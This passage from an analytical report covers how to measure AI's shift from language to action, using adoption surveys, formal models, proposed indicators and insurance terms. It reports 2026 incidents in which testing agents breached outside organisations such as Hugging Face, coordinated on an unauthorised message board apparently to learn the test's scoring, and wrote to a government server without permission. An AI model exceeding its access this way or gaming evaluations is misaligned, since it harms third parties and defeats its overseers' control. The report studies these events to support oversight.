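Both surveys can be right because they cover different groups of firms and measure different things. In an economy of 1,000 firms, ten of them very large, four of the ten could be scaling agents while 220 of the 1,000 use some form of AI. If no smaller firm were scaling agents, only 0.4% of all firms would be doing so. Gondauri and Batiashvili decline to merge adoption surveys into one series for this reason. They also treat using AI, integrating it into a business and delegating decisions to it as separate stages.

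Another problem is that managers might apply "scaling" to different kinds of systems, from an assistant that drafts replies to agents that issue refunds. McKinsey also found that the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on their operating profit had stayed at 37%. Wider use may take time to affect profits, or companies may be adopting agents for work that was never very expensive.

### What the 2026 incidents reached

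A single confirmed incident can establish that an agent is able to get into an outside company's systems without permission, which surveys and averages can't do.

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of a large group of agents that it believed were isolated. Between 11 and 13 July the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored.

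Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. According to Fortune's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, OpenAI worked out four days later, on 20 July, that its own agents were probably responsible and that its test had reached systems outside the company. The attack had begun nine days earlier.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had also breached three real organisations, in misconfigured evaluations going back to April. The public therefore learned of the earliest breach at least three months after it happened. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* adds that code from one of the models ran on 15 outside systems. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, according to Reuters.

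These cases show that agents could reach systems their developers never meant them to touch. They are poor evidence of how often this happens with customers' agents, because the companies were testing hacking skills, sometimes with models they hadn't released. An agent that books flights has less reason to break into anything, though fewer people may be studying its logs.

None of the incidents should be read as a trend from its date of disclosure. A chart of Anthropic's disclosures would show none in June and three in July, although the breaches had begun in April. The number that the public hears about in a year is

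reported incidents = *N* × *d* × *r*

The number of incidents the public hears about is *N* × *d* × *r*, where *N* is the number that happen, *d* is the share that somebody detects, and *r* is the share of detected incidents that somebody reports. If 100 incidents happen and companies detect 10% of them and report half of those, the public hears of five. If the companies improve their monitoring and detect 40%, and a new law leads them to report 90% of those, the public hears of 36, about seven times as many, even though the number of incidents hasn't changed.

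OpenAI's search of its old records, which uncovered the Medicare case, raised *d* in this way. Australia's planned reporting law should raise *r*. More use of agents will raise *N* even if each agent becomes safer. Calculating a meaningful accident rate therefore also requires the number of tasks that agents carried out. AI companies could publish that number, but outsiders can't work it out from the reports.

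### The main measures and their limits

| Measure | Latest value | Date | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action tools as a share of MCP tool downloads (Stein) | 65% | February 2026 | How often agents called the tools |
| Software engineering as a share of tool calls (Anthropic) | Nearly 50% | Early 2026 | The share of tasks, or use of other companies' models |
| Tool calls that appeared irreversible (Anthropic) | 0.8% | Early 2026 | Whether the calls changed anything real or did harm |
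| Length exceeded by one Claude Code turn in 1,000 (Anthropic) | About 42 minutes | February 2026 | How much work the agent completed |
| Sessions with full auto-approval, experienced users (Anthropic) | Over 40% | Early 2026 | Whether anyone was watching closely |
| METR's 50% time horizon, as reported by Faisal | About a working week | November 2026 | How long an agent can safely work unattended |
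| Two-to-four-hour research tasks completed without intervention at OpenAI (TechRadar) | 46% | October 2026 | Success in other workplaces, or whether all the finished work was correct |
| Companies with revenue above $1 billion that are scaling agents (McKinsey) | 40% | August 2026 | What the agents may change, or use in smaller firms |
| US firms using AI (Census Bureau) | 22% | July 2026 | How many use agents |
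| Incidents of agents breaching outside systems that Anthropic has disclosed | 4 | September 2026 | Undetected incidents, or the rate per task |

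## How to tell that a shift has happened

An electricity company could double its spending on AI, buy the best model on the market and still have its staff make every change to the network by hand. Its spending and its model's test scores would both go up, but no AI system would be acting on the grid. Five kinds of evidence bear on whether AI has moved from language to action, and each can change without the others:

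| Kind of evidence | What it covers | Example at the electricity company |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | What someone has bought or built | Chips, megawatts and an AI budget |
| Capability | What the system can do in a test | It picks the right switch in 95% of simulated faults |
| Permission | What it may change, and who has to approve | It may adjust the voltage at 12 substations by itself |
| Use | What it does change | It makes 300 adjustments a day |
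| Consequences | What follows from the changes | Fewer power cuts, or a burnt-out transformer |

The direct signs of a shift are permission, use and consequences. Inputs and capability are indirect signs, because a company needs both before an AI system can do useful work but can have both and still not let the system act.

In *Who Delegates to AI?*, Lee, Cheon and Kim (2026) make a similar division for jobs, separating what AI could do, what existing tools make usable, what workers use AI for, and what workers have delegated to it. To measure delegation, they compared about 888,000 skill files from public GitHub pages with nearly 18,000 task descriptions from a US government database of occupations. A skill file contains instructions someone has written so that an agent can repeat a task.

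Delegation matched measures of what AI can do more closely than measures of how people use chatbots. But in jobs that usually require a master's degree or more, delegation fell as pay rose, which the availability of the technology couldn't explain. Lee and colleagues conclude that delegation has to be technically feasible, but that feasibility alone doesn't explain where delegation happens. Secrecy might explain part of the drop, since a lawyer who handles mergers has less reason than a programmer to publish her instructions on GitHub. A skill file also shows only that someone prepared an agent for a task, and the agent may never have done it.

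### Why the direct signs count for more

When California suspended Cruise's driverless permits in 2023, the company's cars could drive as well as they had the day before, but they were no longer allowed to carry passengers there without a human driver. Anyone could have found the change by checking the state's list of permits, but not by testing how well the cars drove.

Capability tests can also measure the wrong skill. Zhu and Cai describe a 2025 study of agents that operated atomic-force microscopes, which map a surface by moving a tiny probe across it. Models that answered questions about the subject well did not reliably operate the microscope well, and some strayed from their instructions.

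Tests of one technology may miss advances in another. Lee and colleagues cite research that found gas plant operators highly exposed to automation by reinforcement learning. Measures based on language models miss that job, so someone who followed only those measures would have been surprised by the Fadhili gas plant.

Records of how people use a system are better evidence of a shift than test scores, because even a good test shows only what the system could do if people let it. Anthropic reports that, among its own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Anthropic's staff know the product unusually well, however, so their results may not be typical.

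Permission alone doesn't show that a shift has happened, because a company may approve an agent and never switch it on. Records of use may not show whether the agent changed anything. Anthropic, for example, couldn't tell whether the cryptocurrency trades that some agents ordered went through.

Zhu and Cai therefore want developers to report separately what a system attempted, what it completed, what complied with the rules, and what someone outside the system verified. The electricity company's agent might attempt 300 voltage adjustments in a day and complete 290. If 280 of those were within its limits and separate meters confirmed 250, a report of "290 successful actions" would be true but would include 40 that nobody should count yet.

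Agents sometimes act without permission, as when OpenAI's agent wrote a file to an Australian government server. This could be found only in the server's records and OpenAI's logs, not in a register of approved agents. Permission is the best early sign of what organisations intend to let agents do, but finding out what agents did requires records of use and consequences.

### Two formal models of the transition

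Two papers from 2026 try to put the conditions for AI action into a formula. Gondauri and Batiashvili write their function for action capacity as

AC = F(H, K, M, R, P, C, En, T, Ω)

F stands for some function of the nine variables. Gondauri and Batiashvili found figures for only five of them, and most of those are indirect:

| Variable | Meaning | Figures used |
|---|---|---|
| H | Human judgement and oversight | A forecast of jobs created and lost |
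| K | Conventional capital | None |
| M | Capacity of models and software agents | AI investment and adoption |
| R | Capacity of robots | Industrial robots installed and in operation |
| P | Quality of protocols | None |
| C | Computing capacity | Data-centre electricity use |
| En | Available energy | Data-centre electricity use |
| T | Trust that an auditor can check | None |
| Ω | Uncertainty, shocks and institutional limits | None, only cautions about the data |

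Most of these figures describe inputs. The adoption surveys cover use, but mainly of AI tools rather than the delegation of decisions to agents, as Gondauri and Batiashvili acknowledge. None of the figures covers permission. Compute and energy share one figure, so the data can't show whether a country is short of chips or short of power.

Without an estimate of F, the formula can't show whether a company could make up for poor audit records by buying more chips. The paper's list of data to collect is more useful for detecting a shift. It includes how often people override an AI system or reverse its decisions.

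Nogay (2026), in *AI-Native Autonomous Infrastructure (ANAI)*, goes further and specifies how the parts combine. The first formula is an autonomy index for the AI systems in a given infrastructure:

AIx = (D + E + R + M) / 4

D is the share of operating decisions that go ahead without a human override. E is how far the system carries out its own decisions, R is how well it adapts in real time, and M is how far it can modify itself. Each runs from 0 to 1. The second formula, the infrastructure coupling coefficient, measures how deeply AI is built into the infrastructure:

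ICC = Eₚ × Dₚ × Pₚ

The three factors stand for AI's penetration of energy infrastructure, its dependence on data infrastructure and its embedding in physical systems. Multiplying the two results gives the "technological transition potential":

TTP = AIx × ICC

According to Nogay, a technology becomes the next general-purpose technology, comparable to electricity or computing, when TTP passes a threshold, τ. The paper gives no value for τ, but it places manufacturing (TTP 0.64) in the new regime and describes smart grids (0.49) as near it, which suggests that τ lies between those two scores. Finance scores 0.40 and research laboratories 0.27.

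These scores are illustrative, as the paper states, not measured. Manufacturing's score seems too high, since most factory robots still follow fixed programs. The autonomy index is also poorly designed, because a high value in one part can make up for a zero in another. Suppose an AI system constantly revises its advice and updates itself, but a person makes every decision and carries out every change. It could score 0 for D and E and 1 for R and M, which gives an index of 0.5. If its coupling score were 1, its TTP would be 0.5, slightly above the smart grid's, even though it can't act on any infrastructure itself.

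The coupling score works better with multiplication, since an AI system with no connection to physical equipment can't control that equipment, however much data the system has. D is also worth keeping, because a control room could count how many of an AI system's decisions went ahead without an override.

Nogay adds a feedback loop. More AI needs more computing and electricity, AI then helps to run the power grid, and this builds AI more deeply into infrastructure. Nogay assumes in the equations that coupling grows with the total amount of computing. This presupposes much of what needs to be shown, because even a data centre that runs only chatbots would count as progress towards AI-run infrastructure.

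### A simpler model with a bottleneck

A third approach is to ask how many agents each input could support and take the smallest number:

active agents = min(compute, power, access, permission)

A hypothetical electricity company has enough chips for 10,000 agents but only enough power for 6,000. It has issued credentials (logins to its control and business systems) to 800 agents, and its engineers have approved 40 of those to make changes, each at one substation. Only those 40 agents act on infrastructure. The other 760 can read data and give advice, and the remaining computing capacity can serve other purposes or sit idle.

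| Change | Compute | Power | Credentials | Approval | Agents that act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10,000 | 6,000 | 800 | 40 | 40 |
| Buy twice as many chips | 20,000 | 6,000 | 800 | 40 | 40 |
| Approve 500 agents | 10,000 | 6,000 | 800 | 500 | 500 |
| Approve 2,000 | 10,000 | 6,000 | 800 | 2,000 | 800 |
| Approve 2,000 and give each a credential | 10,000 | 6,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
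| Approve 8,000 and give each a credential | 10,000 | 6,000 | 8,000 | 8,000 | 6,000 |

Approval is the limiting factor until it reaches 800, then credentials, then power. More chips help only after the company has power for more than 10,000 agents. In Nogay's model, by contrast, doubling any coupling factor doubles the final score, even if another factor is holding the company back.

Credentials and approval need separate columns because an agent can have one without the other. *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (2026) describes a design that separates them. It ties an agent's identity to the person who delegated authority to it, and uses rules at five levels, from the whole platform down to the circumstances of a single call, to determine what the agent may do. Write operations need stricter authorisation than read operations, and the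 riskiest need approval from several people.

A company can also run out of staff time to approve changes. If each of the 40 agents proposes six changes an hour and an engineer needs two minutes to check each one, the company needs eight engineers checking at all times. Checking changes from 500 agents at the same rate would take 100 engineers, so in practice the company would have to let some changes through without individual checks.

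In the model, none of the four inputs can replace another, but in practice they often can. More efficient software could halve each agent's power use, raising the number of agents the power supply can support from 6,000 to 12,000. An on-site gas turbine could also raise that number without a new grid connection. An agent without a credential can ask an employee to make a change or hire somebody to do it. If operators routinely follow the advice of the 760 unapproved agents, the figure of 40 greatly understates AI's influence on the grid.

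A company can also move some of its work to another jurisdiction. A taxi company could launch in Texas before California, and the company with the substations could rent computing abroad. But it can't move the substations, so it still needs its own regulator's approval for them. Substitution therefore weakens the limits on compute and power more than it weakens the need to get fixed equipment approved.

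More seriously, approvals and credentials are rules, not physical limits like chips and electricity, so an agent that ignores its instructions isn't bound by the figure of 40. If the company's software doesn't enforce the approvals, all 800 agents with credentials could make changes, and more could if they found a way to share logins. An assessment of the danger should therefore start with the 800, even though the 40 is the right figure for a manager planning next year's work.

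### Indicators worth tracking

The following indicators are this report's own proposals. Their thresholds apply to one industry at a time and are judgements about when a change would be too large and lasting to dismiss as a set of pilot projects.

| Indicator | Unit | Data source | Threshold | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write actions without a person's approval | Share of write actions, by how serious a mistake would be | Logs of the systems that receive the actions | Over half of the actions that are hard to reverse, for a year | Shows permission that people actually use |
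| Equipment under AI closed-loop control | Share of capacity, such as megawatts | Plant records that an inspector has checked | 10% of capacity, across five unrelated operators, for a year | Leaves out advice and short trials |
| Agent-initiated payments | Value per month, after refunds and transfers between one owner's accounts | Banks and payment companies | 1% of a country's online retail spending | Buyers and sellers bear the cost of mistakes |
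| Time between robot interventions | Median working hours, counting remote help | Customers' maintenance and support logs | 40 hours, across at least 100 robots at customers' sites | Shows whether robots replace labour or move it elsewhere |
| Corrections | Changes that someone had to reverse or repair, per 1,000 | Records of the service or plant | No higher than for staff doing the same work | Separates acting from acting well |
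| Insurers' acceptance | Share of new business liability policies that cover agents on the same terms as employees | Insurance filings and brokers | Half | Insurers lose money if they misjudge the risk |
| Regulators' acceptance | Permits for unattended operation that a regulator has renewed after reviewing the results | Public registers | Renewals in three countries | A renewal draws on experience, while a first permit draws on promises |

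The first indicator has to separate actions by seriousness. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 changes in a day, of which 990 are edits to draft reports and ten switch off power lines. If a person approves only the ten, 99% of the changes go ahead without approval, but people still control every change that affects the grid.

Any measure of the shift also has to count approval by people separately from approval by software. In Cursor's coding tool, Auto-review mode uses an AI classifier to judge actions that need context, while ordinary rules handle many others. The classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and the agent can often find a safer way to continue. Only about 7% of chats in this mode interrupt the user. These figures come from the company and describe a mode designed to reduce interruptions, but they show how much of the checking has already passed from people to software.

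Payments would be easier to track than most actions because banks already record them. Stein says the count of payment tools was part of a trial monitoring project with the UK's financial authorities. Regulators could use such a count as an early warning and check bank records to see whether agents are making purchases. Banks would first need a way to identify payments made by agents, which a signed mandate could provide.

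Forty hours between interventions is one working week. The better of the two imaginary robots that moved parts into boxes managed only 11.3 hours. A company could reach 40 hours by giving its robots easier work, so the figure means little unless the company reports it separately for each kind of task.

### What insurers accept so far

Insurance is a useful sign because insurers have to put a price on an agent's mistakes. At the end of 2026, insurers were moving away from covering those mistakes under ordinary policies. In January, the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, published optional clauses for general liability policies that exclude harm arising from generative AI. National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* reports that the insurer Berkley has introduced an "absolute" exclusion for claims arising from any use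 of AI.

Insurers had filed 2,369 generative-AI exclusions for such policies across 49 states by the middle of the year, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. A filing lets an insurer use an exclusion but doesn't show how many customers' policies include it, and many of the filings may contain the same standard wording.

Specialist policies have moved in the opposite direction. National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks* describes a policy that the insurer Cowbell plans to offer small and medium-sized US businesses from 1 January 2027. It is meant to cover losses when an agent exceeds its authority or acts without a required approval. The electricity company's other 760 agents pose a similar risk. Munich Re covers errors by AI models up to $50 million, but according to an insurer quoted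 in the Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, no one offers the billions of dollars of cover that the largest AI companies want.

Insurers may have added the exclusions because they think agents are too unreliable to cover, or because they have noticed that agents now do enough to produce claims. Both could be true, and the second would be a sign of growing use. The terms of the new policies will be more informative than their number. Bloomberg Law notes that some cover only a named model used for its declared purpose, so a company that switched to its backup model in an emergency might lose its cover.

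### False signals

Electricity use is easy to misread. Suppose a data centre's average load rises from 100 to 150 megawatts, with 48 of the extra megawatts coming from people making more videos and 2 from agents. Those 2 megawatts would support 4,000 agents at 500 watts each, but the load would have reached 148 megawatts without them. If the number of agents and their energy efficiency then both doubled, 8,000 agents would still use only 2 megawatts.

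Counts of agents depend on which kinds are included. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) leaves out agents that work only in one field, such as coding. That is reasonable for a study of general-purpose products, but it means the index omits much of the field where agents are most active. Another survey, which Stein cites, found that about three-quarters of 67 agents specialised in software engineering or operating computers.

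A count of running agents also misses programs that an agent wrote and left in place, like the one that recovers QuEra's laser. The indicator for closed-loop control should therefore include these programs but list them separately from models that make decisions as they run.

The opposite mistake is to count old automation as AI. For decades, protective relays have cut off damaged power lines without human approval. Asséo and Candelon write that conventional automation has already taken over much of the work in factories and warehouses. A rise in unattended equipment is therefore evidence about AI only if someone has checked what controls the equipment.

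Approval records can also mislead. An operator who has to approve 600 changes in an eight-hour shift has 48 seconds for each. If she accepts all of them, the share of unapproved actions is zero, but the software is making the decisions. The problem would show up in a comparison of her rejection rate with the share of changes that an independent check finds to be bad. If that share is 2%, she should be rejecting about 12 changes a shift.

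### Coding, laboratories and grids

Coding passes the test most clearly. Experienced users often let Claude Code run without approvals, and software engineering is by far the largest use in Anthropic's sample of tool calls. The work also has visible consequences: agents rewrote Bun, and its developers released the result. The regressions in the released software are consequences too. It is less certain whether code written by agents needs more repairs than code written by people, which the corrections indicator would measure.

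Some laboratories let AI systems act on their own, but only within narrow limits. Carnegie Mellon's agent could throw away a plate and repeat an experiment by itself, and QuEra's program could reset a laser with nobody present. Both count as action, but both were pilots that the participants reported themselves. Zhu and Cai similarly conclude that autonomous laboratories have been shown to work within set bounds, but not to run reliably without supervision. A year of routine operation at several unrelated labs, with outsiders checking both the results and the robots, would be much stronger evidence of a shift.

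Power grids show the weakest direct signs of a shift, despite the most impressive investment. Companies are planning gigawatts of new supply for AI, and the US government is paying for models that could speed up grid studies. But eGridGPT and the software planned for Orlando both leave changes to the grid to an operator, so neither reaches the step that would count as control. Nogay's score of 0.49 for smart grids describes how close they might be to that step in theory.

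Yokogawa's AI agents have been given control at the Fadhili gas processing plant. If they are still in control after several years, with fewer interlock trips and with the insurer's knowledge, that would be strong evidence of a shift in gas processing. On a power grid, a comparable first sign would be that the operator lets an AI system change the output of power stations without approving each change, and the regulator renews its consent after the first bad storm.
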